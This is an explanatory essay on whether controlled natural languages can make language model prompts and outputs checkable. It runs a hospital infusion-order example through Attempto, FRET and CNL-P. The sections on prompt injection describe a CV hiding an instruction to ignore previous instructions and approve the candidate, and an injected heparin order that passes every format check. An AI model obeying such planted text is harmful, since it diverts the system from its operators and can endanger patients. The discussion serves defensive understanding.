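# Can controlled natural languages make language model inputs and outputs more verifiable?

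## What is a controlled natural language, and what does it mean to verify a model's text?

A controlled natural language is a version of a natural language, usually English, with a deliberately restricted vocabulary and grammar. Anyone who reads the parent language can read it with little or no training, and some controlled languages are strict enough for a program to work out what each sentence means. Aircraft mechanics follow manuals written in one such language, and air traffic controllers talk to pilots in another. Controlled languages are relevant to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because these models take in and produce ordinary prose, which other software can hardly check.

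The term "controlled natural language" has always been used loosely. In *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (2014), Kuhn counted 100 such languages derived from English since 1930 and proposed a definition to cover them. A controlled natural language is based on exactly one natural language and differs from it mainly by being more restrictive in vocabulary, grammar or meaning. Speakers of the base language can still understand its texts intuitively and correctly, "at least to a substantial degree". It must also be deliberately designed, which excludes jargon that develops naturally among specialists. Esperanto does not meet the definition because it draws on several languages, and logical notation does not because untrained readers cannot understand it. Kuhn objects to the common phrase "a subset of English" because many of these languages alter English grammar slightly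 or add brackets and colours.

*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) still uses this definition almost unchanged in its review of 133 studies of languages for stating what software must do. It describes these languages as a compromise between natural language and formal notation. Formal notation avoids the ambiguity of natural language, but a customer who cannot read it cannot confirm that it describes the right system.

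### Languages for readers and languages for machines

Nearly half of the languages in Kuhn's survey aim to make text easier for people to understand. About half aim to present a formal notation in a readable form, and few aim to do both.

Simplified Technical English is one of the controlled languages meant for human readers. ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns the standard, traces it to a request from airlines whose staff had to maintain aircraft from English manuals. Of these airlines, 80 per cent were from countries where English is not the main language. The current issue, from January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words, each generally with one meaning and one part of speech. In the examples from ASD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, "fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, never to decrease, and writers use "start"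 instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". Writers put instructions in the imperative and begin the sentence with any condition that the reader must know before a step. They may add the technical nouns and verbs of their own trade. The rules and dictionary remove much ambiguity, but Kuhn judges that programs still cannot interpret the text reliably.

Attempto Controlled English is a controlled natural language that researchers at the University of Zurich first presented in 1996 for software specifications. A parser (a program that works out the grammatical structure of a text) translates each sentence into first-order logic, a notation for statements about "every" and "some" object. Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Interpretation Rules* begin with "Each ACE sentence has only one meaning" and then specify that meaning where ordinary English would allow several. In "A customer enters a card with a code",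 the phrase "with a code" modifies "enters", not "a card". "A cat is an animal" means only that some cat is an animal, so a statement about all cats needs "every".

The table shows one hospital rule in five forms. JSON, in the fourth row, is a text format that programs use to exchange data as named fields and values.

| Form | The rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English | A doctor signs every order. |
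| Simplified Technical English | Make sure that a doctor signs each order. |
| Attempto Controlled English | For every order there is a doctor who signs the order. |
| JSON | `{"document": "order", "applies_to": "all", "signed_by": "doctor"}` |
| First-order logic | ∀x (order(x) → ∃y (doctor(y) ∧ signs(y, x))) |

The last line means that for every x, if x is an order, then there is some y such that y is a doctor and y signs x. This allows different doctors to sign different orders, which is surely what the hospital wants. The ordinary English sentence can also mean that a single doctor signs all the orders. Readers of the simplified version must use common sense to choose between these meanings. For the JSON version, the choice falls to whoever wrote the receiving program, because JSON doesn't define what "applies_to" means.

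Attempto gives the sentence a single reading, though not always the one the writer intended. Under the rule in Attempto's *ACE 6.7 Syntax Report*, whichever of "a" and "every" comes first governs the rest of the sentence. If someone types the ordinary sentence unchanged, the parser therefore interprets it as referring to a single doctor and reports no error.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that any controlled natural language is, for practical purposes, a formal language. This is fair for the languages the paper considers, which translate into logic. Attempto, for example, looks like English, but its writers have to learn its rules much as they would learn those of a programming language. The claim does not fit Simplified Technical English, however.

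### Tokens, agents and prompt injection

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. The model uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The prompt is the text this process starts from.

The mechanism is the same in a conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, explains that a chat application keeps separate messages from the developer (the "system" message), the user and the model, then joins them into one sequence, often with special tokens to mark whose turn it is. These markers are a convention the model learned in training. Two models in the documentation's example were trained from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform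 far worse with the wrong ones.

Many systems now let the model act as well as write. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that "AI agent" has no settled definition, and its working definition is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal. A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as one that searches patient records or sends an email. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out.

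Older software keeps code and data apart by design, but an agent that reads a letter receives the letter's words in the same input sequence as its developer's instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that commands and untrusted documents share the same natural-language text in many applications of language models, and that labels or dividing marks between them are useful but are not a hard security boundary.

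Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker places instructions in the data that a model reads, to divert the model from its task. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Security specialists call this an indirect injection because the candidate never had access to the system.

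In his title, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Engineers largely solved that problem with parameterised queries, which mark part of a request as data so that the database engine can never run it as a command. A language model has no such internal division between data and commands. It only predicts the next token, and David C thinks a similarly complete fix may never come. If a model can use tools, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

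### A hospital example

The following case is an invention, kept small so that one can count everything in it. A hospital runs an assistant that uses a language model to read referral letters from outside doctors and propose infusion orders. Every order has the form "Give DRUG at RATE mL per hour for DURATION hours". A grammar, meaning a finite set of rules that determines which strings are allowed, describes the whole language:

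```
order    → "Give " drug " at " rate " mL per hour for " duration " hours"
drug     → one of 40 names on the hospital's list
rate     → 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 200
duration → 1 | 2 | 3 | … | 24
```

That makes 40 × 200 × 24 = 192,000 possible orders. All three blanks are closed fields, meaning each takes only a number or an item from a fixed list, and none has room for a sentence. The session fixes the patient, so no order can name another patient. The letter, however, is free prose from outside the hospital and may contain anything, including an injected instruction.

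### Five meanings of "verified"

Suppose heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is on the list, and the assistant proposes an order for it. Saying that someone has verified the order could mean any of five things.

1. The text parses. "Run heparin at 20 an hour overnight" fails, though any nurse would follow it.
2. Its values have the right types. "Give heparin at 900 mL per hour for 10 hours" has the right shape, but 900 lies outside the permitted range.
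3. It is consistent with stated rules. If the hospital caps every infusion at 2,000 mL in total, an order for 200 mL per hour over 24 hours breaks the cap, at 4,800 mL, although each number is in range.
4. It means what its author or source meant. The letter asks for 20 mL per hour for 10 hours and the assistant writes 200. The total comes to exactly 2,000 mL, so the order passes every check above and gives the patient ten times the intended amount. What failed is faithful translation, the carrying over of the letter's meaning into the controlled language.
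5. It is true, or safe to act on. The referring doctor may have made a mistake, or the patient may have started to bleed since the letter went out. An accurate copy of a bad request is still a bad order.

The list is ordered from least to most by how much a checker has to know beyond the text itself. Passing a later check does not imply passing the earlier ones. For example, the sentence that fails to parse in the first item could still be exactly what the doctor meant and right for the patient.

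A grammar is enough to check whether a text parses. In the hospital example it is also enough to check the types, because its rules list every permitted value. A looser grammar that accepted any string of digits as a rate would need a separate range check. Software can also apply a grammar while the model is writing. *A Roadmap for Tamed Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that no prompt can formally guarantee the structure of the output, whereas constrained decoding can keep the output well-formed by giving probability zero at each step to any token that would break the grammar. In one of the paper's simple examples, a model may write only digits when it computes the value of a mathematical expression. Asked for 7 × 8, such a model cannot answer "roughly fifty", but it can still give a wrong number, such as 54.

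Only some stated rules can be written into the grammar. The cap on total volume depends only on the rate and the duration, and the language is finite, so an engineer could in principle add the cap by listing the permitted pairs. That would leave 147,480 of the 192,000 orders. The grammar cannot enforce a rule against heparin for patients who already take another blood thinner, because the patient's other medications are listed in the record, not in the order. A program can still check an order against such a rule, provided that it can look up the record and the record is correct.

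A grammar for the output cannot check whether the meaning is correct. The strings with 20 and with 200 are equally well formed, and telling which is correct requires a comparison with a letter in unrestricted prose. Attempto's guarantee of a single meaning does not ensure correctness either. It covers what a sentence means under Attempto's rules, but the author may have meant something else, as the rule about doctors' signatures showed.

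Writing a text in a precise language does not establish that it is true or safe. Kuhn rates a language's precision by how well a reader can get from a text's symbols to its meaning. He expressly sets aside the problem of connecting those symbols to things in the world, because it affects every language, including formal logic. For example, even if an order for heparin is written flawlessly, the bag on the stand may contain a different drug or the wrong strength.

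Engineers often use "verification" more narrowly than this. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes verification, which assesses whether a system works as specified, from validation, which it groups with specification as part of defining the system's purpose. In this narrower sense, the hospital could verify that every order respects its 2,000 mL cap even if that cap is dangerous for a small child.

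Prompt injection can produce text that is verified in some of the five senses but not in others. If an attacker inserts the line "Give heparin at 200 mL per hour for 10 hours" into a referral letter and the assistant copies it out, the order parses, its values are in range and it respects the cap. It is also faithful to the words of the letter, though not to anything the referring doctor meant.

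## How much can a controlled language express?

The hospital's order language has 192,000 sentences, and none of them contains "if", "every" or "not". It can express an order for heparin, but not the 2,000 mL cap or the rule about doctors' signatures. Richer controlled natural languages can express both rules, but the richer a language is, the harder it is for a program to work out what a text means and what follows from it.

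### Kuhn's four scales

Kuhn places languages on four scales, each from 1 to 5.

- Precision is how far the text alone settles its meaning. Programs can interpret a language reliably from level 3 upwards. At level 4 a formal grammar leads from each text to logic, and at level 5 fixed rules also settle everything that follows from the text.
- Expressiveness is the range of statements a writer can make. Level 2 requires statements about every individual and verbs that relate two things, such as "signs". Level 3 adds negation and general if–then rules, level 4 adds statements about all properties or relations, and level 5 covers anything one person can communicate to another.
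- Naturalness is how easily speakers of the parent language read the text. At level 4 each sentence is good English, but a page of them is clumsy and repetitive.
- Simplicity is the length of a complete description of the language. One page earns a 5, up to ten pages a 4, and anything longer a 3. Languages at levels 1 and 2 have no complete description, because they take English for granted.

| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
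|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| First-order logic | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Attempto Controlled English | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Simplified Technical English | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Full English | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Propositional logic can join whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but it cannot represent their internal structure. By Kuhn's criteria, Simplified Technical English differs from full English only in scoring one point higher for precision. Its rules remove ambiguity, but writers can still discuss any subject. The hospital's order language would probably score 5 for precision, 1 for expressiveness, 4 for naturalness and 5 for simplicity.

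Across the 100 languages in the survey, more precise languages tend to be simpler but less natural and less expressive. Kuhn reports that precision has a rank correlation of 0.90 with simplicity, −0.67 with naturalness and −0.66 with expressiveness, where 1 means that two scales put the languages in the same order and −1 means the opposite order. Formalized-English is an exception on expressiveness. It scores 5 for precision and 4 for expressiveness, but its writers have to produce phrases like "[bird with chrc a good health]". No language in the survey that programs can interpret reliably has the full expressiveness of English.

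Restricting a language doesn't guarantee precision. The phraseology that US air traffic controllers use has more than 300 fixed sentence patterns. It scores only 1 for expressiveness, but still only 2 for precision. Controllers may switch to ordinary English when no pattern fits, and some patterns are given only as prose advice about what to mention.

### How Attempto turns English into logic

Attempto Controlled English is nearly as expressive as first-order logic, yet its sentences still read naturally, so it is a good example of how the translation works. Its construction rules determine which sentences are legal. Words such as "every", "if" and "not" are built in, and users add their own nouns, verbs and adjectives. A simple sentence has a subject, a verb, any objects the verb needs, and optional phrases saying how or where. The grammar marks each verb as taking zero, one or two objects.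 Writers build longer sentences with "and", "or", "if … then", negation and relative clauses (those starting with "who", "which" or "that").

Some of these rules forbid constructions that cause problems in ordinary prose. Countable nouns need a word like "a" or "every" in front, so "Nurses are employees" is not allowed, and the writer must choose between "Every nurse is an employee" and a weaker claim. A passive sentence must name whoever acts, as in "Every order is signed by a doctor".

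The interpretation rules then select one meaning for each legal sentence. In full English, "A nurse calls a doctor who knows a patient and stops a pump" could mean that either the nurse or the doctor stops the pump. Under Attempto's rules, the parser arrives at one reading as follows.

1. The relative clause starting at "who" modifies "doctor", the noun immediately before it.
2. The clause could continue past "and" only if the writer repeated "who". The writer did not, so the clause ends at "patient".
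3. "Stops a pump" therefore has the same subject as "calls a doctor", which is the nurse.
4. Each "a" introduces a new individual.

In simplified form, the result is a list of individuals and a list of facts about them:

```
individuals: A, B, C, D
facts:       nurse(A), doctor(B), patient(C), pump(D),
             calls(A, B), knows(B, C), stops(A, D)
```

In first-order logic, this means that some A, B, C and D exist for which all seven facts hold. To say that the doctor stops the pump, a writer adds a second "who": "A nurse calls a doctor who knows a patient and who stops a pump". The last fact then becomes stops(B, D). Attempto's *Logical Background*, a set of course slides, describes the real format as a flat variant of first-order logic, which makes it easier to record when two phrases refer to the same thing.

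"Every" creates a structure inside the structure. "Every nurse checks a pump" becomes

∀x (nurse(x) → ∃y (pump(y) ∧ checks(x, y)))

or, in words, for each nurse there is some pump that she checks. Different nurses may check different pumps. To say that they all check the same one, the author writes "There is a pump that every nurse checks", which moves the pump to the front:

∃y (pump(y) ∧ ∀x (nurse(x) → checks(x, y)))

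Full English leaves both options open, as it did with the doctors who sign orders.

The nesting also affects pronouns. In Attempto, "it" or "him" refers to the most recent noun phrase that agrees in gender and number, is accessible, and is not the subject of the same verb phrase. A noun inside an "every" sentence, a negation or a question is not accessible from the next sentence. After "Every nurse checks a pump", the sentence "It is broken" is not allowed, because the first sentence introduced no particular pump. Within one if–then sentence, a pronoun in the "then" part can refer to a noun in the "if" part, as in "If a nurse finds a pump then she checks it".

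Phrases with "the" are more dangerous. A sentence containing one can be legal and have exactly one meaning, but not the meaning its author intended. Suppose a protocol reads "There is an old order. There is a new order. A nurse cancels the order." Under the recency rule, the nurse cancels the new order, though the author may have meant the old one. If the text hasn't mentioned an order, "the order" introduces an unspecified one.

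Attempto scores 4 rather than 5 for precision because the translation does not determine every inference. Kuhn notes that many conclusions drawn from sentences with plurals, or with words like "must", depend on extra assumptions that users have to supply.

### Why expressiveness limits automatic checking

Once rules are written in logic, a program can check whether they are consistent. For example, "Every trainee is a nurse", "Every nurse signs some order" and "Some trainee signs no order" cannot all be true. The program can use the same check to test whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, because it follows exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion contradict each other (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025, *Natural Language Satisfiability*).

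How hard this is depends on the grammar. Ian Pratt-Hartmann, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, worked out the difficulty for a series of small fragments of English, several of them with colleagues. The table gives the worst case for each fragment, illustrated with hospital vocabulary.

| Constructions allowed | Example | Cost of checking consistency |
|---|---|---|
| "Every", "some" and "no" with "is a" | Every trainee is a nurse. | Nearly trivial |
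| The same, plus verbs with an object | Every nurse checks some pump. | Nearly trivial |
| "Is a" sentences, plus relative clauses | Every nurse who is not a trainee is a supervisor. | NP-complete: no known method is fast on every text |
| Relative clauses and verbs with an object | Every nurse who checks some pump is a supervisor. | Grows exponentially with the length of the text |
| The same, plus pronouns that refer to the closest possible noun | Every doctor who knows a surgeon trusts every nurse who trusts him. ("him" = the doctor) | At least exponential, and probably worse |
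| The same, but the writer may choose which noun a pronoun refers to | The same sentence, with "him" = the surgeon | Undecidable: no program can answer correctly for every text |

Verbs with an object, on their own, add almost no computation to checking consistency. Relative clauses alone make the problem NP-complete, and combining them with such verbs makes it take exponential time. The last two rows contain the same words, but "him" refers to different people. When "him" is the doctor, the formula never has to relate more than two individuals at once, and logic with only two variables is decidable. When "him" is the surgeon, the formula has to relate three, and no general procedure can check consistency in a language that allows such links freely.

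Small words can add just as much difficulty. Madusanka and colleagues also allow negated nouns such as "non-nurse", which take the fragment containing verbs with an object from nearly trivial to exponential. Number words have a similar effect. "At most 5 nurses check at most 4 pumps" belongs to a fragment as hard as the one in the fifth row.

Attempto has relative clauses, transitive verbs and numbers, and it lets writers label nouns ("a nurse X") and refer back to any accessible label. As a result, no program can decide, for every Attempto text, whether it is consistent. If a text contains a contradiction, a complete theorem prover will eventually find it. If it contains none, the prover may run for ever, and a user waiting for the result can't tell which case applies. Pratt-Hartmann designed E2V, a small language with 15 simple grammar rules, so that consistency would be decidable, but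 Kuhn scores it one point below Attempto for expressiveness.

These are worst cases, and ordinary texts may be much easier. Madusanka and colleagues generated random sets of sentences and found that the number of sentences, nouns and verbs is usually enough to predict whether a set is consistent. The difficult sets lie in a narrow range where about half are consistent. This is only mild reassurance, because a hospital's rulebook isn't random. I think it matters more that checking one order against one patient's record is far easier than proving something about the whole rulebook, which is where undecidability is a limit. The record lists finitely many drugs and events, and a program can go through them all.

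### EARS, FRET and the share of requirements that fit

Engineers often write requirements, which state what a system must do, in much narrower languages. Many of these languages consist of templates with blanks to fill in. Darif and colleagues found that most of the approaches they reviewed lacked software to support them.

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, or EARS, has five templates. According to *PAGE* (2025), its designers analysed real specifications and kept a small set of patterns that covered most practical cases. For an infusion pump they give sentences like these:

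- Always: "The pump shall display the rate."
- On an event: "When the bag is empty, the pump shall sound an alarm."
- In a state: "While the battery is low, the pump shall show a warning."
- For an optional feature: "Where the pump has a drug library, the pump shall display the drug's name."
- For unwanted behaviour: "If the line contains air, then the pump shall stop."

EARS fixes the words between the blanks but lets each blank hold any text. A program can find the condition in an EARS sentence without interpreting it.

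FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA, goes further. Its language, FRETISH, originally had five fields around the word "shall", as Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, describe: scope, condition, component, timing and response. Only the component and the response are compulsory. The condition and the response are expressions that are either true or false at any moment, such as `battery > 0`. A pump requirement might read:

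```
when air_in_line Pump shall within 10 seconds satisfy stopped
```

FRET translates such sentences into temporal logic, which describes how things change over time. Write a for "air in line" and s for "stopped", and let each step last one second. The sentence then amounts to

(a → F≤10 s) ∧ G((¬a ∧ X a) → X F≤10 s)

Here F≤10 means "at some point within ten steps", G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The first half of the formula covers a pump that already has air in the line when it starts, and the second half covers every later moment at which air appears. This follows the rule in *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) that a condition triggers the response when it becomes true, or if it is true at the beginning.

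Writing the meaning out like this exposes gaps. A pump that stops for one second and then restarts satisfies the formula. If the air stays in the line and a nurse restarts the pump, the formula does not require a second stop. Keeping the pump off requires a further requirement, perhaps with the timing "until". Leaving the timing out is worse, because FRET then defaults to "eventually", which lets the pump stop at any later time.

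FRET's designers have been extending what it can express. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds a probability field and a new kind of condition that, combined with the ten timing options, lets users require that something happen infinitely often. FRET still has no quantifiers ("every" or "some") over individuals, so Farrell and colleagues added variables to stand in for them in seven requirements for an inspection rover.

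Few figures exist for how many real requirements such languages can express. *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020) presents Rimay, a language for financial software, and tests it on four specifications that were not used to design it. Rimay could express 405 of 460 statements, or 88 per cent. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that a tool called Req2Spec correctly formalised 71 per cent of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch. The second figure reflects both the language and the tool, since a requirement could fail because the target language could not express it or because the tool misread the English. Each figure comes from a single industry, and I wouldn't expect either to hold for clinical instructions, which leave more to judgement.

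A requirement can also fit the template and still be incomplete. Farrell and colleagues took 14 requirements for an aircraft engine controller from an aerospace company and wrote them all in FRETISH, using the plain pattern of condition, component and response. After talking to engineers and studying 20 test cases, they added 28 more detailed requirements. According to *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), all 28 needed an "until" clause that the originals had left out. FRET also does not check that the detailed requirements together cover the original ones. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which applies the tool to a robot that helps people dress, notes that the link between a parent requirement and its children is purely organisational.

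### Three instructions from the ward

Suppose the hospital wants to put three instructions into a controlled language.

1. If the pump detects air in the line, it must stop within 10 seconds.
2. Two nurses must independently check every heparin order.
3. Slow the infusion if the patient looks unwell, unless there is a good reason to continue.

The pump instruction is the FRETISH sentence above, and it fits once somebody has decided whether the pump must stay off.

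The heparin instruction can be written in Attempto if it is worded carefully. "Two nurses check every heparin-order" is a valid sentence with the wrong meaning. Because "Two nurses" comes first, the same pair must check every order, and the plain plural means that they act as a group. The correct version is "For every heparin-order each of two nurses checks the heparin-order", which requires two separate checks per order by nurses who can be different for each order. The second nurse could still look at the first one's answer, so "independently" needs its own rule.

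EARS would accept the third instruction, because it accepts any text in its blanks, but a program could not check that text. In FRETISH or Attempto, a writer would face several problems.

A vague phrase such as "looks unwell" can be replaced with a threshold, or given a name and defined elsewhere. *Monitoring ROS2* has a threshold condition for a robot, which holds when current and wind speed have both stayed above set limits for ten time units. The hospital could do the same with blood pressure, but then a grey, sweating patient just above the limit would no longer count as unwell. One of the engine requirements uses a name instead, and requires only that the controller satisfy `controlObjectives`. Similarly, the ward could have a field called `looks_unwell` that a nurse sets to yes or no. Because this is a closed field, a program can check what happens next, but the nurse still has to judge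 whether the patient looks unwell.

The phrase "unless there is a good reason" makes an exception without listing the cases it covers. Designers usually write the list and accept that it will miss some cases. Attempto also has negation as failure (Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn, 2009, *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*), which lets an author make a rule apply whenever "it is not provable that" the patient has an exemption. The rule then applies by default, even to a patient whose exemption nobody entered in the record.

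The nurse may also be unsure. Attempto can express that a nurse believes something, but not how strongly. The number in FRET's probability field describes how likely the component is to behave as required, so the hospital would need a separate field to record that a nurse is 70 per cent sure a patient is bleeding.

Finally, a doctor who overrides the instruction will want to say why. Neither EARS nor FRETISH has a slot for reasons inside the sentence. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (Peng, 2025) describes another requirements template, Volere, which keeps the rationale in a separate field. The hospital could add a field like this and let the doctor explain in ordinary English. Colleagues could judge the explanation, but a program could check little more than whether the field was filled in.

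## Does writing the instructions in a controlled language make them checkable?

The hospital's assistant needs instructions that define its job, the rules it must follow and the order in which it works. The hospital writes them, so they are trusted text, unlike the referral letters. Developers normally write such instructions as ordinary prose in the prompt. If the hospital used a controlled natural language instead, a program could check some things before the assistant ran, such as whether every name in the prompt refers to something. The program could not check whether a rule means what the hospital intended, and the model might still fail to follow a well-formed rule.

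### CNL-P, a controlled language for prompts

Xing, Liu and colleagues presented CNL-P, a controlled natural language for writing prompts, in *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025). A CNL-P prompt describes one agent in up to five blocks, and only the first is required.

- Persona: the role the model should play.
- Constraints: the rules, each written as a label followed by a description.
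- Types: the kinds of value the prompt uses, such as a list of options or a record with named fields.
- Variables: names for pieces of data, each with a type.
- Worker: the workflow. Its commands run in sequence or under IF conditions. A command can instruct the model, ask the user for input, display a message or call a tool.

Writing this by hand would be tedious, so Xing and colleagues supply a converter, a language model with a long prompt on how to fill in each block while keeping the user's own wording and inferring as little as possible. Conversion can still go wrong. One of the original prompts asks the model to act as a DIY expert and ends with a first request, for help with an outdoor seating area. The converter turned that request into a DISPLAY command that is grammatical but, if followed literally, would make an agent show users their own question.

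The checking tool turns the prompt into structured data, then searches that data for errors. According to the paper's appendix, a language model does part of this work.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Split the persona and constraints into labelled parts | Program |
| Work out the structure of the workflow | Language model |
| Translate the declared types into Python | Language model |
| Check variable declarations and compare values with their types | Program |
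| Check what a description or constraint means | Nobody |

Xing and colleagues use a language model to parse the workflow because its keywords, such as CALL, also appear in ordinary prose, which makes the workflow very hard to parse with fixed rules. They expect the model to get the structure right "in most cases", but when it makes a mistake, the program checks a different workflow from the one the author wrote.

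### What the experiments measured

The checker found all 47 errors in a set of faulty prompts and raised no false alarms. Given the same prompts, GPT-4o correctly located and explained 36 of the errors, but it also reported errors that weren't there. In one prompt, a user's region was "JP", although the declared type allowed only US, CA, AU, UK and IN. GPT-4o missed this error every time, but a program that checks the value against the list of allowed regions will always catch it.

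The 47 errors came from 14 types that Xing and colleagues devised by comparing the errors that compilers report in ordinary code with the features of CNL-P. They wrote three templates by hand and had GPT-4o apply them. The test therefore shows that the checker finds the kinds of mistake it was built to find. Nobody collected the mistakes that people make in real prompts, so the share of those that the checker would catch is unknown.

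Another experiment tested whether models can follow the unfamiliar format without an explanation. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, did six classification tasks with 50 examples each, such as picking the right answer to a probability problem. They were about as accurate as with ordinary prompts. This suggests that models can follow the format, but it doesn't support the abstract's claim that CNL-P improves the quality of responses. The tasks also had short standard answers, so the results are little evidence of whether an agent keeps to a long list of rules.

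Six people compared CNL-P with two simpler templates that put headings over ordinary prose. The four programmers strongly preferred CNL-P. The two non-technical raters, from education and a business school, also thought it organised a procedure more rigorously, but they rated it lower for readability because they struggled with the types and variables. Two raters are very few, but their complaint matters because Xing and colleagues say they designed the language for non-technical users.

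### What the checker cannot see

In CNL-P's grammar, a constraint consists of a label, a colon and a description. The label can be any word, and the description can be any sequence of words, with optional references to variables. The checker can follow the references, but it doesn't interpret the rest of the text.

One of the paper's sample prompts, for a fitness assistant, contains the constraint "FORBID: Share only safe and verified health tips". Taken literally, this forbids the assistant from sharing safe tips. A person can guess what the author meant, and a model probably can too. The checker doesn't flag the error because CNL-P assigns no meaning to the word FORBID.

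This also explains how Xing and colleagues can rate CNL-P on Kuhn's scales as both reliably interpretable by programs (3 for precision) and as expressive as full English (5 for expressiveness), a combination that no language in Kuhn's survey achieves. The two scores come from different parts of the prompt. Programs can interpret the types and references, which express very little, while the descriptions can express anything because they are ordinary English.

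Here is a CNL-P prompt for the hospital's assistant, with two deliberate mistakes:

```
[DEFINE_AGENT: InfusionAssistant]
  [DEFINE_PERSONA:]
    ROLE: You read referral letters and propose infusion orders
  [END_PERSONA]
  [DEFINE_CONSTRAINTS:]
    VolumeCap: Never propose an order under 2000 mL in total
  [END_CONSTRAINTS]
  [DEFINE_TYPES:]
    Order = { drug: text, rate: number, duration: number }
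  [END_TYPES]
  [DEFINE_VARIABLES:]
    letter: text
    order: Order
  [END_VARIABLES]
  [DEFINE_WORKER: "Propose an order" OrderWorker]
    [INPUTS] <REF>letter</REF> [END_INPUTS]
    [OUTPUTS] <REF>order</REF> [END_OUTPUTS]
    [MAIN_FLOW]
      [SEQUENTIAL_BLOCK]
        COMMAND-1 [COMMAND Draft an order from <REF>letter</REF>
                   RESULT order: Order SET]
        COMMAND-2 [CALL propose_order WITH {order: <REF>letter</REF>}]
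      [END_SEQUENTIAL_BLOCK]
    [END_MAIN_FLOW]
  [END_WORKER]
[END_AGENT]
```

Suppose the tool `propose_order` accepts only a value of type Order. COMMAND-2 passes it the letter, which is text, so the checker would report a type error. But the checker would accept the constraint, which mistakenly has "under" instead of "over". As written, the constraint forbids the assistant to propose the heparin order that the referring doctor wanted, which comes to 200 mL, but allows it to propose 4,800 mL.

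A stricter language would help, but only indirectly. Attempto would also accept the inverted cap, but it would translate the rule into logic that a program could apply to last month's orders. The hospital would soon notice that the rule rejected ordinary orders.

CNL-P's checks can also miss contradictions between rules. *Arbiter* (2026) examined the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found four direct contradictions. One part of the prompt tells the model to "ALWAYS use" its to-do list tool, while the instructions for saving code changes say never to use it. If Anthropic moved both sentences into a CNL-P constraints block, they would still pass the type checks. *PromptMN* (2026), a later prompt language with reserved keywords, leaves its prose "deliberately unconstrained", so it can miss such contradictions too.

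### Permissions in a controlled language

Some instructions set permissions, such as which files an agent may read or how much it may spend. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry a signed digital credential stating whom they act for and what they may do. It also considers what language the permissions should be written in.

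Ordinary English is the easiest to write and can describe open-ended tasks, but the meaning of a phrase like "sensitive data" depends on context. South and colleagues conclude that English is not reliable enough on its own. Structured permission languages such as XACML, a standard format for access rules, are unambiguous, and ordinary software can enforce them. They work well for things one can list, such as folders and web addresses, but are less suited to tasks. Their definitions also become long and often have to change from one system to the next.

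In an appendix, South and colleagues describe controlled natural languages as a possible middle ground. They warn that a language that is too loose brings back ambiguity and exposes the model to prompt injection, while one that is too tight has the same drawbacks as XACML. Their argument is short, and they neither design nor test such a language. By their standard, CNL-P is too loose for permissions, because a permission written as a constraint would be as vague as any other English sentence. The hospital's order language is at the tight end and couldn't state a permission at all.

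South and colleagues recommend an arrangement that doesn't require users to learn a new language. A user might write that the agent can use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into structured rules, the user reviews them, and software enforces them. The researchers admit that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, and that attackers could try to manipulate the model that translates.

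### Rules the model is asked to obey

A permission in a prompt is only a request, whatever language it is written in. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce policies, calls this "Pretty Please enforcement".

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents obey a rule that leaves almost nothing to interpret. The agent must put the comment `# @tracked` directly below the first line of every Python function it adds or changes. They added the rule, in four wordings, to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks and ran each version three times. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

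| Wording | claude-opus-5 | claude-sonnet-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Add the comment…" | 78.0 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2 | 49.4 | 20.4 | 0.8 |
| "If you add or modify…" | 64.2 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| "Never add or modify… without…" | 70.7 | 17.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

All four wordings require the same thing, so the differences can't come from ambiguity. The conditional wording did worse than the direct one in all three cases where the differences between wordings were statistically significant. Simplified Technical English and most EARS templates put the condition first, but an order that helps a mechanic may not help a model. However, the study tested only one rather trivial rule, with one sentence for each wording. The two open models also ran in different software from the Claude models, which may explain some of the open models'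 very low scores.

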